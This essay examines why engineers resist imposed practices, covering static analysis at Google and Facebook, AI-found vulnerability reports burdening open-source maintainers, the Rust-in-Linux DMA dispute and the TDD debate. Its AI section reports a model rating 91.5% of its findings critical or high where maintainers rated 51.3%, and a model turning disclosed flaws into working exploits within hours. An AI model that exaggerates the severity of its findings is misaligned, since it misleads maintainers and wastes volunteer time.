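*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three failed attempts to introduce FindBugs, which checks Java programs. In 2006 Google began running it every night and listing the results on a dashboard, but few engineers visited it. The team behind it then sorted the warnings by hand and filed reports about the most important ones. During a special week in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings but fixed only 640, or 16%. If each warning took half an hour to review, the engineers would have spent about three hours reviewing for each fix.

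Many of the remaining warnings were correct but not important enough to act on. Google's engineers therefore count a warning as an "effective false positive" if a developer sees it and does nothing, even if the defect is real. With this definition, the formula gives the cost per defect fixed, which is closer to what an advocate needs to know.

In the third attempt, FindBugs posted its warnings during code review, when a colleague checks a change before it enters the shared code. Although the timing was convenient, this attempt also failed. Google dropped it in 2011, partly because effective false positives had made developers lose confidence in the tool and partly because colleagues with different personal settings saw different warnings.

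Tricorder, which Google built later, also shows warnings during code review, but its checks must meet a stricter standard. Each warning must be easy to understand and include guidance on fixing the problem, and fewer than 10% of a check's warnings may be effective false positives. Anyone who dislikes a warning can click "Not useful" to send a complaint to the check's writers. If such clicks exceed 10%, the Tricorder team disables the check until its writers improve it. The 10% limit was somewhat arbitrary at first, but Sadowski and colleagues think it suits developers well.

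In January 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, while "Not useful" received about 250 clicks. The second figure understates the number of useless warnings, since a developer can ignore one without clicking anything.

The complaints led to improvements. About once a week, someone reported that a check on a text-formatting function was wrong. The check was right every time, but users didn't realise the function accepted only one kind of placeholder. The team added this fact to the warning, and the complaints stopped. An advocate who thought her colleagues were careless might have reminded them to read the documentation instead.

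Google lets a check stop a program from compiling only if the check has no effective false positives. Before switching on such a check, the tool team finds every existing violation, prepares the fixes and sends them to the code's owners for approval. In a survey of developers who received these fixes, 57% were happy to have them, 41% were neutral and 2% responded negatively. Management typically didn't require anyone to use static analysis.

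Facebook compared overnight lists with warnings at review time more directly. Distefano and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, first ran their tool Infer on the company's Android code every night and assigned 20 to 30 of the issues to suitable developers. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20% were false. When Infer began commenting during code review, developers fixed more than 70% of the issues it raised. The paper's explanation is that a warning about old code forced developers to turn their attention from one problem to another, which might not concern their own work, whereas during review they already had the relevant code in mind.

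Chance can't account for such a large difference, even with only 20 to 30 issues on the overnight list. But the two groups of issues differed, because the nightly run examined all the existing code while the review comments normally covered only problems that a new change had introduced. Old defects in working code may matter less, because testing has already caught many of the serious ones. In a Google survey, developers considered 74% of the issues caught during compilation to be real problems, compared with 21% of those found in code already in use. Facebook's fix rate may also have been higher because a colleague was watching. At Google, reviewers typically withhold approval until the author has dealt with every comment.

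Facebook treats security warnings differently because a missed flaw can do so much harm. Its security tool, Zoncolan, shows developers only the most reliable types of warning. A security engineer on duty checks less certain ones before developers see them, and specialists search through the rest. Security staff still have to deal with the false positives, but that is part of their job.

Both companies succeeded by changing what their tools required of developers, not by making a stronger case for fixing bugs. This supports the explanation that the daily effort causes the resentment. But Google's "Not useful" button also gave developers some control over the tool, so the Google case can't fully separate this explanation from the one based on control.

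### Flaws found by AI in 2026

Many open-source maintainers have no tools team to filter warnings for them, and AI has made it much easier to find possible flaws in their code. Security researchers record publicly known flaws in a catalogue called CVE. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 93,450 new entries between the start of 2026 and 9 November. The total for all of 2025 was about half that.

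The best public record of what happens to AI-found flaws comes from the AI company Anthropic. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its models for finding flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) relays VulnCheck's criticism that Anthropic's public ledger lists only 217 flaws as fixed, with another 4,866 reported to maintainers. By that count, maintainers have fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

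This is too pessimistic. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or 12%. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the 217 are only the flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, whereas the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Readers can follow the trend using the dashboard's earlier figures, which Coopersmith (2026) shared with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

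| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of flaws patched doubled while the backlog tripled. VulnCheck's count of only 15 new fixes between early September and November also makes the recent pace look worse than it was. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) puts Anthropic's count of patched flaws at 421 in September, so that count rose by 208 over the same period. Both companies have an interest in the result, since VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the models.

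They also disagree about accuracy. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's findings and confirmed 94.2% as real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix. Google would count the flaws that won't be fixed as effective false positives. The rate also excludes 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers without the same outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for all findings.

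The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a much worse experience. Of 34 published reports from Anthropic, they rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and had yet to decide on nine. Only 24% of the decided reports were real vulnerabilities. If each report took an hour to check, the maintainers spent about four hours for every minor flaw. One likely reason is that years of scrutiny have left few flaws to find in curl's code.

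### Whether maintainers resent the tone or the workload

People who search for flaws reply that attackers will find them anyway. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that Anthropic expects AI to scan much of the world's code soon, and adds that attackers can use the same abilities. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says one of Anthropic's models turned recently disclosed flaws into working attacks within hours, for roughly $2,000 each.

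This is a good argument for telling maintainers about serious flaws. It is a weaker argument for publishing the details before they have a fix, since that also makes attacks easier. It also doesn't show how urgent most reports are. VulnCheck knows of attacks using only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic, though attacks can go unnoticed and some of the fixes may have prevented them. Even if attackers would find every flaw, volunteer maintainers would not have any more time to fix them.

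Maintainers' requests suggest that those hours are the main problem. In a May 2026 update, Anthropic said that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design fixes. According to Cornelißen, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues since 26 October because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Curl had already ended its bug bounty, which paid people for finding flaws, in January 2026. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wanted to remove the incentive to submit poorly researched reports, many of them written with AI.

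The quarrel between Google and FFmpeg was harsher in tone but had a similar cause. FFmpeg is a largely volunteer project whose software processes much of the world's video. In 2025 Google's AI found a flaw in FFmpeg's code for playing an obscure video format from a 1990s game. FFmpeg's developers complained publicly that a rich company was sending volunteers reports with a publication deadline when it could have sent fixes or money. The deadline also reduced their control over their schedule.

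More accurate reports will not necessarily reduce the workload. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) states that AI reports have gone from mostly worthless to high-quality. Anthropic's reports average between seven and eight per project. A volunteer who receives eight might need an hour to check each and five hours to fix each real flaw. If two are real, she would have 18 hours of work. If all eight are real, the reports would do more for her users, but she would have 48 hours of work, which would take twelve weeks at four hours a week.

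Sending a fix with each report helps only if the maintainer can trust the fix. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic promises to include a suggested fix where possible and to contact a project before sending large numbers of reports. But *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, 2026) found that two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rarely repaired six complex flaws completely without breaking something else. Stronger models were available by the end of the year and may do better. A maintainer still has to read and test the fix before taking responsibility for it.

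As a small comparison, Cornelißen's own flaw-finding service reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, an average of eight each, and the projects have fixed 80% of them. The service checks every finding and includes evidence that a maintainer can follow. Its reports may also be older or easier to act on than Anthropic's, and Cornelißen has an interest in making the service look good. Still, the result suggests that checking findings carefully before reporting them matters more than the number of reports per project.

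Tone probably makes matters worse. According to an analysis that Cornelißen cites, Anthropic's model Claude rated 91.5% of its findings critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. An exaggerated rating implies that a maintainer has left users in serious danger, and it also pushes her to put the report ahead of other work. Still, public quarrels probably overrepresent people who feel insulted, and even there the maintainers mostly asked for fewer reports, better checking, fixes or money, none of which a more polite report would provide.

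## Settling who does the extra work for Rust in the Linux kernel

Overworked maintainers often ask people who bring them problems to do the extra work themselves. In January 2025 a group of Rust developers made that offer to a Linux kernel maintainer, promising to look after some Rust code they had written that depended on his part of the kernel. He refused. Within two months Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over what goes into it, had overruled him, and both the maintainer and his loudest critic had given up posts in the project.

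### An experiment that developers could undo

Linux 6.1, released in December 2022, was the first version to support Rust. Miguel Ojeda, who leads the Rust for Linux project, later described the purpose in a patch (a proposed change to the code) titled *rust: conclude the Rust experiment*. The kernel's developers wanted to find out whether Rust was worth the trade-offs "technically, procedurally and socially", and would remove it if it wasn't (Ojeda, 2025). They meant to use it mainly for new drivers, the code that lets the kernel operate a device such as a graphics card.

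A driver has to call functions in other parts of the kernel, which C programmers maintain. The Rust developers therefore needed some cooperation from people who had never asked for Rust.

The Rust for Linux developers had trouble getting cooperation from the filesystem developers. At a conference in May 2024, Wedson Almeida Filho, a Rust for Linux maintainer, presented Rust interfaces to the kernel's filesystem code. Ted Ts'o, who maintains a widely used Linux filesystem, objected that he would keep improving the C code and would not fix any Rust code that broke as a result. He also said that nobody was going to force all the filesystem developers to learn Rust. Almeida Filho resigned that August, writing that he no longer had the energy to respond to some of the "nontechnical nonsense".

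Ts'o (2025) remembered a different problem. He wrote in February 2025 that the interfaces on Almeida Filho's slides were too complex to expect C programmers to understand, which made them an unwise way to convince those programmers that Rust was a good thing. Both accounts may be right, since Almeida Filho could have met with unfair hostility and also have picked a discouraging example for an audience that didn't know Rust.

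### What a wrapper does and how it breaks

The 2025 dispute concerned direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write the computer's memory without going through the processor. Almost all devices need it for reasonable speed, as Corbet (2025) explains in *Resistance to Rust abstractions for DMA mapping*, an article for LWN, a news site that covers kernel development. Hardware varies in how it handles DMA, but the kernel's DMA code hides most of the differences, so a driver only has to call a few C functions.

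One of these functions allocates memory that both the processor and the device can use. A C driver requests a certain size, and must then check that the request succeeded, stay within the memory it receives, and free it with another function. The C compiler does not check that the programmer has done all this.

A wrapper is Rust code that calls the C functions on the driver's behalf and enforces the rules. It stores the address and the size together, rejects attempts to read past the end, and gives the memory back automatically when the driver is done with it. The wrapper needs some `unsafe` code because the Rust compiler can't check what happens inside a C function, but drivers built on it can mostly avoid `unsafe`.

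Kernel developers often change internal functions, and whoever changes one normally repairs all the code that calls it. Suppose a maintainer adds a required argument to the function that allocates DMA memory. She can update the C drivers herself, but the Rust wrapper around that function also stops compiling, and someone who knows Rust has to fix it. That one fix serves every Rust driver, whereas 20 drivers with their own copies of the wrapper would need 20 fixes.

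Other changes are harder to notice. If the C function stops clearing the memory before handing it over, the wrapper still compiles, but Rust drivers may read leftover data that the wrapper treats as valid. James Bottomley, another kernel developer, thought this was the core of the complaint about Rust. Bottomley (2025) wrote that the wrappers encode the C functions' unwritten contracts, so a C programmer can break Rust code with an ordinary change.

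### The refusal and the offer

On 8 January 2025, Janulgue (2025) posted the eighth version of a patch that added a Rust wrapper for some of the DMA functions. The patch added 273 lines, all in the kernel's separate `rust` directory. Christoph Hellwig, who maintained the DMA code, rejected it in one line that asked for no Rust code in `kernel/dma`, although the patch had put none there (Hellwig, 2025). When Ojeda asked what he suggested, Hellwig told the Rust developers to keep the wrappers in their own code "instead of making life painful for others".

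Danilo Krummrich replied that the Rust developers, of whom he was one, were already doing so. They had written one wrapper for all Rust drivers and offered to maintain it. A later version of the patch, which Janulgue posted on 21 January, listed separate maintainers for the wrapper.

Hellwig rejected the offer on 28 January. He wrote that he did not want another maintainer, and that anyone who wanted to make Linux impossible to maintain should do it in their own driver instead of "spreading this cancer to core subsystems". He specified that "this cancer explicitly is a cross-language codebase and not rust itself". Three days later he called Rust one of the best new languages and encouraged people to use it for new projects, but promised to do everything he could to keep it from spreading in Linux.

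Hellwig's explanation of the word did not settle the matter. In a longer message on 18 February, he wrote that the Rust bindings, the code that connects Rust to C, would "creep everywhere like a cancer". He was still arguing against mixing languages, but the people who wrote the bindings could reasonably think he was also describing their work.

### Whether the offer removed the burden

Hellwig had written a fair amount of Rust himself, and he objected less to having to learn it than to dividing the kernel between two languages. He argued that Linux had survived for so long because it had no internal boundaries. A developer who finds a better way to do something can change it throughout the kernel. If some of the affected code is in another language, she has to learn that language or wait for someone who knows it. Giving the wrapper its own maintainer would not remove this boundary and might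 make it more permanent.

He also questioned the purpose of the experiment. Fixing existing memory errors would require improving the existing C code, he argued, and some core maintainers were resisting even simple checks for integer overflow (numbers growing too large for their allotted space). If the aim was to make drivers easier to write, a new language would push more work onto the overworked core maintainers. He remembered constant rewriting from one language to the other and back on mixed-language projects he had worked on.

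Jason Gunthorpe (2025), another kernel developer, denied that the burden rested entirely on the Rust developers and gave an example of Rust making extra work for C programmers. During the preparation of Linux 6.14, Torvalds put off a pull request (a maintainer's request that he accept a set of changes) for the memory-management code because it broke the Rust build. Andrew Morton, who had sent it, removed six patches and sent the rest again. The developer who wrote the six had to revise them and wait for the next version of Linux.

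Defenders of the offer replied that the wrapper was one more user of functions that thousands of lines of C already called. Corbet pointed out that copying the wrapper into each driver, as Hellwig suggested, would make the kernel harder to maintain, and that no interesting driver could be written in Rust without DMA. One maintainer's refusal could therefore have ended the experiment. Ojeda told Hellwig that someone else could do most of the work, even if Hellwig's changes occasionally broke the Rust code.

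They also disputed Gunthorpe's example. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2025), one of the most senior kernel maintainers, blamed a fault in the build tools that people had missed over the holidays. He thought this very different from a change to a C function that forces someone to disable one driver. Torvalds (2025) added that he had built the kernel with Rust for about a year without seeing such a failure before. Developers fixed the fault before the end of the merge window, the short period in which Torvalds accepts new features. By contrast, an ordinary build error on i386, an old family of PC processors, went unfixed until the third test release.

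One postponed pull request in a year is a minor disruption. However, Torvalds's comparison with C failures doesn't account for C making up nearly all of the kernel, which gave it far more opportunities to fail. Gunthorpe argued that so few Rust failures reached Torvalds because the affected maintainers were already catching them. In the storage code, the Rust developer Andreas Hindborg had been repairing the Rust side after C changes. When Gunthorpe altered a C function that had a Rust wrapper as a test, the Rust build failed immediately.

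The offer therefore removed the work of writing and repairing Rust but left C maintainers with some checking and waiting. For example, a maintainer might change a function on Monday and update all the C code by evening, only to find that the Rust build fails. She writes to the wrapper's maintainer and receives a fix on Thursday. This takes perhaps ten minutes of her time, but her change is three days late. If the delay makes her miss the merge window, she has to wait for the next one, and a release cycle lasts about nine weeks.

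### Martin's appeal to shaming

Hector Martin led Asahi Linux, a project that makes Linux run on Macs with Apple's own processors. His team had written its graphics driver in Rust, and with each new kernel version it had to adapt any of its code that the main kernel hadn't accepted. On 3 February, Martin (2025) urged the Rust developers to merge the wrapper over Hellwig's objection if Torvalds stayed silent. He accused "old entrenched maintainers" of sabotage and thought the word "cancer" justified action under the kernel's code of conduct. He had also been posting about the dispute on social media.

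Two maintainers of the kernel's graphics code, which was an early adopter of Rust, gave some of the angriest replies. In *On community influencing*, Vetter (2025) compared Martin's posts to gasoline poured over someone trying to put out a fire. Dave Airlie agreed, writing that "being toxic on the right side of an argument is still toxic".

Martin answered that he was tired of calling out hostile behaviour politely and seeing nothing change. "If shaming on social media does not work, then tell me what does," he wrote. Torvalds told him to accept "that maybe the problem is you" and said that social media "brigading" (directing a crowd of followers at an opponent) made him want nothing to do with Martin's approach. Krummrich, who had more at stake in the DMA wrapper than most, advised Martin to stick to consistent technical arguments and build bridges. Martin replied that such arguments might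 get code into the kernel but couldn't make its community less hostile to newcomers.

Martin stepped down as maintainer of the kernel's support for Apple processors and resigned as leader of Asahi Linux a week later. In *Resigning as Asahi Linux project lead* (2025), he admits to being abrasive at times. He denies brigading, and in an update from May 2026 he writes that people accused him of it "simply for pointing out these problems and problematic individuals in public". The kernel dispute was the last of several causes he gives for leaving. Others were burnout, endless demands from users, falling donations and the harassment of his family. According to the update, he spent much of the following year pursuing his complaints in private, also without success, and has contributed nothing to the kernel since resigning.

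Martin's posts did not cause Hellwig's refusal. Martin says he learned of the dispute from an LWN article published on 30 January, two days after Hellwig had turned down the offer of another maintainer. The posts did provoke opposition to Martin himself. The better evidence for this is Torvalds's description of his own reaction, since Vetter's report that the posts had a chilling effect on other contributors relied on private feedback. Yet Torvalds didn't turn against Rust, and he ruled in its favour two weeks later.

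The public messages do not show when Torvalds made up his mind or whether the public pressure influenced him. Martin's defenders could argue that the publicity hastened that ruling, since Krummrich had asked in January for a decision from Torvalds or Kroah-Hartman and neither gave one in public for weeks. But according to Hellwig's message of 18 February, Torvalds had already said in private that he would merge Rust code over a maintainer's objection.

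### The ruling and the rule on repairs

Torvalds published his ruling on 20 February, in reply to another complaint from Hellwig. A maintainer controls his own code, Torvalds wrote, but not who uses it. No maintainer has to learn Rust or accept Rust code into his part of the kernel. A maintainer who ignores Rust has no say over the Rust wrappers around his functions, but he can get one by helping to maintain them. When a C function changes, the Rust developers have to fix whatever breaks in their code.

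Before the end of the month Hellwig stepped down as maintainer of the DMA code, and Marek Szyprowski took over. The 17 March version of the wrapper went into the kernel. Janulgue's final patch records Hellwig's objection next to the other developers' approvals.

Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, thought that at most two of three promises made by the project's leaders could be true. As Pinchart (2025) understood them, the leaders had said that no maintainer has to deal with Rust, that no maintainer may block a wrapper around his functions, and that no released kernel may contain Rust code that fails to compile. But a maintainer who ignores Rust might change a function and break a wrapper he wasn't allowed to block. If the Rust developers haven't repaired it by the deadline, either Linux ships with broken code or he has to deal with Rust after all.

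Torvalds replied that developers should expect some breakage and could find it in linux-next, a test version that combines everyone's pending changes daily. He later declined to set a fixed rule for when he would refuse a pull request. The Rust project's written policy was a little more specific. C maintainers may break Rust code temporarily, for example while working on urgent fixes, but the code should be repaired as soon as possible, ideally before the change reaches Torvalds.

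Gunthorpe reconciled these statements by explaining that a single change may break the Rust code as long as the complete pull request compiles with Rust switched on. He described the resulting division of work roughly as follows.

| Task after a change to a C function | Who does it |
| --- | --- |
| Update the C code that calls the function | The developer who made the change |
| Update the Rust wrapper | The Rust developers who look after it |
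| Check that everything compiles with Rust before asking Torvalds to accept it | The senior maintainer for that part of the kernel |
| Hold the change back if the wrapper isn't ready | The same senior maintainer |

This interpretation slightly weakens the promise that no maintainer has to deal with Rust. Gunthorpe did not think the remaining duty was especially new or difficult. He blamed the trouble on confusing messages and expected maintainers to manage once somebody told them clearly what to do. The Rust developers could have avoided part of the argument by asking for an extra build before each pull request and promising to fix whatever failed.

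In April 2025 the new wrapper failed to compile for systems without DMA, and Fujita (2025) fixed it by adding one line on the Rust side. The Rust developers had kept their promise, but this was an easy case because the fault was in the wrapper and no C programmer had to wait for the fix.

### From experiment to permanent part of the kernel

At their annual summit in December 2025, the leading kernel maintainers declared the experiment a success. Ojeda told them that the amount of Rust in the kernel had grown fivefold in a year and that millions of Android devices were running some of it, according to LWN's *Leading items* (2025). He then submitted the patch that removed the word "experiment" from the documentation.

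At the summit, Kroah-Hartman also gave some evidence about Hellwig's forecast. He said he had worried about how Rust drivers would interact with the core of the kernel but had seen far fewer interactions than he expected. This early result is encouraging, but Kroah-Hartman supports Rust, the kernel still had few Rust drivers, and Hellwig was predicting what would happen over many years.

The Rust developers had taken on much of the checking, as they had promised. Ojeda said he had to test linux-next every day to find problems with the Rust build, and Torvalds relied on others to resolve conflicts between changes to Rust code because he was less sure of his own ability there. In his *Rust for Linux* slides from the same month, Ojeda counted about 300 people who had ever submitted Rust patches, while the kernel as a whole listed 1,800 maintainers. If the Rust code keeps growing faster than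 the number of people who can repair it, C maintainers will have to wait longer for fixes.

The promise that nobody has to learn Rust is also narrowing. Airlie expected the graphics developers to stop accepting new drivers in C in about a year, around the end of 2026. A programmer who knows only C could then still work on existing graphics drivers but couldn't contribute a new one. Ojeda had warned Hellwig in February 2025 that Rust would affect more maintainers as its use grew. Airlie thought no part of the core kernel should depend on Rust for another year or two.

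The developers of systemd, the software that starts and manages other programs on most Linux systems, chose a different boundary. Their 2026 rule allows Rust in new components but not in the core libraries. This is close to the view of Hellwig, who wrote on 4 February 2025 that he absolutely supported Rust in new code bases. The rule is also easy to apply, because anyone can see whether a file belongs to a core library.

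But such a rule would not have prevented the DMA dispute. Janulgue's patch did not change the core C code, so the rule would probably have allowed it. Hellwig objected to Rust code elsewhere that depended on his functions. A new Rust component that calls a C library depends on it in the same way, and someone still has to repair the component's wrapper when the library changes.

### Which explanations of the resentment fit

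Loss of control explains Hellwig's refusal better than the amount of work does. He turned down an arrangement under which other people would have written and maintained the Rust code, and he complained that Torvalds could force whatever he wanted on maintainers. Torvalds also saw the dispute as one about control. But Hellwig had a practical reason for wanting control, since he wanted to keep the kernel easy to change as a whole. A maintainer who expected a mixed code base to become unmanageable would have refused the same offer even if he didn't mind being overruled. We can't tell from the messages whether Hellwig refused for that reason or because he objected to being overruled.

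Gunthorpe and Pinchart instead wanted to know who would have to do the extra work. They weren't asking anyone to remove Rust, and Gunthorpe was glad when the written policy became clearer. Ts'o had raised a similar objection in 2024, and Torvalds's ruling gave him the rule he had asked for, that the Rust developers repair their own code. The explanation that advocates shift work onto the wrong people fits these maintainers well, and a clear division of work was at least part of the remedy.

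The daily work that Rust created in early 2025 was too small to explain such a fierce dispute, though maintainers may reasonably have feared that it would grow. Exaggerated claims about safety also contributed little to the dispute. Hellwig said he would love a more memory-safe kernel, and he did not argue about how much security Rust adds. Advocates may instead have understated the extra work when they told C maintainers that they could ignore Rust completely.

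Moral accusation explains the hostility to Martin, the clearest backlash in the case, but not Hellwig's position, which he had taken before Martin intervened. Hellwig still wanted no Rust in Linux after Ojeda politely told him that he understood his reasoning, agreed with part of it and would welcome any suggestion. Hellwig's opposition may not have been backlash, since he traced it to his experience of other mixed-language projects rather than to anything the Rust developers had done.

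Hellwig's response is a poor guide to how most maintainers would react to a similar offer. Ojeda wrote that a few parts of the kernel had declined to get involved with Rust, while other maintainers had already helped. The storage maintainers had an arrangement much like the one Hellwig rejected, in which Hindborg repaired the Rust code after C changes, and it attracted far less attention. The DMA dispute ended because Torvalds had the authority to end it. In a project without someone with that authority, the same refusal might have kept Rust out for good or forced the Rust developers to find an offer that Hellwig would accept.

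## Addressing engineers who do not follow the practice

When no one like Torvalds can overrule a refusal, an advocate has to persuade colleagues who are free to keep refusing. Some advocates of test-driven development (TDD) tried questioning their colleagues' professionalism. In 2004 Tim Bray, one of the designers of the XML data format, wrote that programmers who knew about TDD and didn't use it should be "waking up in the night in a cold sweat". He told managers to make their engineers start. Blodgett (2007) quoted the passage in *I Can't, in Good Conscience, Ignore TDD for Much Longer*, a title that suggests it moved at least one reader towards the practice. Other programmers came to resent being spoken to like this.

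### Hansson's revolt against TDD

David Heinemeier Hansson (2014) attacks TDD in *TDD is dead. Long live testing*, published on 23 April 2014, and describes how he changed his mind about it. He recalls that TDD at first felt like "a courteous invitation to a better world of writing software". He learned to write automated tests through it and is still grateful for that. He soon stopped writing the tests first, but began to feel guilty as the advocates grew "louder and angrier". He would return to TDD for a few weeks, then drop it again when he thought it was harming his designs.

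He hid these lapses. In public he at best hinted that he didn't always write tests first, and at worst kept recommending the practice as "the right way", which he now regrets. He writes that advocates had used TDD to beat down nonbelievers and declare them unprofessional. He announced that he did not write software test-first and would no longer apologise for it.

This is unusually direct evidence of backlash because Hansson identifies the advocacy that turned him against the movement. But he was writing a polemic and may have simplified his history to suit it. His account still shows two causes. He stopped writing tests before code because he thought the method made his programs worse, and he would probably have stopped even if every advocate had been polite. The accusations explain why he hid this and eventually attacked the whole movement instead of quietly recommending a different kind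 of test.

Concealment also harms the advocate, who hears agreement and doesn't learn where the practice fails. Bray himself had lapsed by the time he wrote *TDD Heresy* (2009), in which he admits that he starts a project by sketching several versions of the code and adds the tests once the design settles. He jokes about "sin" and hopes that no member of the "TDD church" will object. Ron Burk suggested in a comment on the post that an orthodoxy survives because everyone believes they are the only one breaking the rules. His explanation is consistent with the editor recordings of people who said they practised TDD but rarely followed it strictly, although some of them may have meant something looser by the term.

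### Robert Martin's case for professional duty

Robert C. Martin, a consultant and author, did most to connect TDD with professional standards. He made the case in *Professionalism and Test-Driven Development* (Martin, 2007). Bache (2010) reports that his book *Clean Code* compared a developer who doesn't believe in TDD to a doctor who doesn't believe in washing her hands. Bache habitually wrote tests first herself, but she rejected the comparison. She had worked for years with Andrew Dalke, a critic of TDD, and did not consider him unprofessional.

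Martin answered Hansson two days after the essay, on the blog of the software company 8th Light. He defended the stridency because "as an industry, we suck", and wrote that programmers who don't use TDD "or something as effective as TDD" should feel bad. But his argument was more moderate, and he had no objection to Hansson's slower tests of the whole system if programmers trusted them enough to release the program whenever the tests passed, and if the tests finished in seconds or minutes. He argued that such tests let programmers tidy the code without fear, and that tidy code lets the team keep working fast. He doubted that Hansson's tests could meet both conditions, since he guessed that tests run through the user interface reach only a little more than half the code.

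A week later Martin's tone had changed. In *Professionalism and TDD (Reprise)* (Martin, 2014), he names Hansson among several critics of TDD whom he considers honourable professionals, and he promises not to call people who disagree with him unprofessional. He compares them to the doctors who rejected Ignaz Semmelweis. In 1847 Semmelweis had doctors wash their hands before examining pregnant women, and deaths on his maternity ward fell six-fold. Martin writes that the doctors who rejected him were doing their best with what they knew, but that today the profession would expel anyone who refused to wash. He expects the profession to require TDD in the same way, and would not be surprised if the law one day did too.

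Martin's comparison with Semmelweis excuses critics of TDD only until the evidence is in. It also assumes what Martin had to prove, because Semmelweis could show his colleagues a six-fold drop in deaths, while no study of TDD has isolated a benefit of that size from writing the tests first. Martin admits that he may be "dead wrong" about the parallel, but it still tells a programmer that she will probably be remembered alongside the doctors who let patients die, which makes it hard for her to take as a technical argument.

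On 19 May, Martin tried to build on common ground. Hansson had just said in public that a feature isn't finished until it has tests. Martin replied, again at 8th Light, that something so important should obviously come first. But an important step doesn't have to come first. For example, checking that the landing gear is down is critical to a flight, and pilots do it near the end.

### The conversations between Beck, Hansson and Fowler

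A more productive exchange began when Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software design, pointed out a typing error in one of Hansson's posts and Hansson asked what he thought of the argument. They talked for an hour. Hansson had a similar talk with Kent Beck, TDD's main populariser, who suggested that all three continue in public. *Is TDD Dead?* (Fowler, 2014) contains minutes of the five video conversations that followed between 9 May and 4 June.

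Fowler, Beck and Hansson began by distinguishing self-testing code from TDD, which the quarrel had confused. Fowler calls a program "self-testing" if it comes with automated tests that show whether it still works. TDD is one way to produce such a program. All three wanted self-testing code, but Hansson objected to people who treated TDD as a moral duty, particularly a style of TDD that relies on mocks. A mock is a stand-in for a real part of the system, such as the database, that lets a test run quickly and in isolation. Beck said he rarely used mocks, so part of Hansson's attack did not apply to TDD as Beck, its best-known advocate, practised it.

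In the third conversation Beck proposed four constraints for deciding how to get feedback on code:

- Frequency is how soon the programmer wants to know whether a change works.
- Fidelity is how accurately a pass or a failure reflects the real state of the program.
- Overhead is how much she is prepared to pay for the feedback.
- Lifespan is how long the software is likely to last, including the chance that nobody will keep it.

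Suppose a team is choosing between two sets of tests for a payroll program. One replaces the database with mocks and finishes in five seconds, so programmers can run it after every change. The other uses a real database and takes ten minutes, but it catches faulty database commands that the mocks would accept. A company that will use the program for ten years can justify having both, but it may need neither for a website that will close after a two-week promotion. An engineer can point to these constraints to explain why she isn't writing tests first, without implying that she is lazy.

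The minutes show how far the three moved towards each other, and where they did not.

| Question | Hansson | Beck | Fowler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where does TDD fit? | A small part of his own work | Often, but only about half of what he wrote at a recent hackathon | Some programs; it suited a presentation tool he built but not the software behind his website |
| Can a team test too much? | Yes, and every extra test is more code to change later | Yes; programmers should delete tests that cover nothing new, unless they help explain the code | Yes, if changing the tests takes more effort than changing the code |
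| Why do some tested programs become needlessly complicated? | TDD pushes programmers that way, one test at a time | Programmers make poor design decisions | Programmers want to isolate their code from everything around it |

The last question, whether TDD was to blame for bad design, stayed open. Hansson gave an example in which about ten lines of code had grown to about sixty so that each layer could have its own tests. Beck answered that blaming TDD for this was like driving a car to a bad place and blaming the car. Hansson thought the only convincing reason for the layers was to make isolated testing possible, so he blamed the method. They also disagreed about whether a clean, testable design always exists. Beck was optimistic that a programmer who keeps looking will find one, and Hansson called this "faith-based TDD". Nobody could produce a large public program that would settle the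 disagreement.

Several things made these conversations more productive than the essays. The three had talked privately before they argued in public. Beck said his goal was to understand the trade-offs, not to agree. They looked at actual code, and Beck volunteered cases where TDD had not suited him. According to the minutes, Hansson had started the dispute because people were afraid to say that TDD wasn't working for them, and Beck answered most questions with "it depends", which makes that easy to admit. But all three were famous programmers, and none could give the others orders. A junior engineer whose manager believes in TDD might find it harder to be frank.

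Robert Martin found the outcome amicable but incomplete. In his own post, *Is TDD Dead?* (Martin, 2014), he objects that the three had discussed TDD as a matter of personal taste, although most programmers work in teams. He imagines a team in which half the members write many small, fast tests and half write a few slow ones. The slow tests delay everyone, and the gaps in coverage leave the first group too unsure to tidy the code.

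This is a good reason for a team to agree on how fast its tests should be and how much code they should cover, but a weaker reason to insist on TDD, because a colleague who runs the finished tests can't tell whether they came before or after the code.

### How the maintainer of actix-web withdrew

The participants in the 2014 dispute were sure of their standing, but Nikolay Kim was in a weaker position in January 2020, when Rust programmers criticised actix-web, his framework for building web services, for the third time. Their technical complaint was sound. Rust normally allows only one reference at a time that can be used to change a given item of data. Kim had used `unsafe` code to write his own container type, which allowed several such references to the same data, so one part of a program could keep using memory that another part had already freed. RustSec's *bespoke Cell implementation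 allows obtaining several mutable references to the same data*, an entry in a public database of flaws in Rust packages, confirms the fault.

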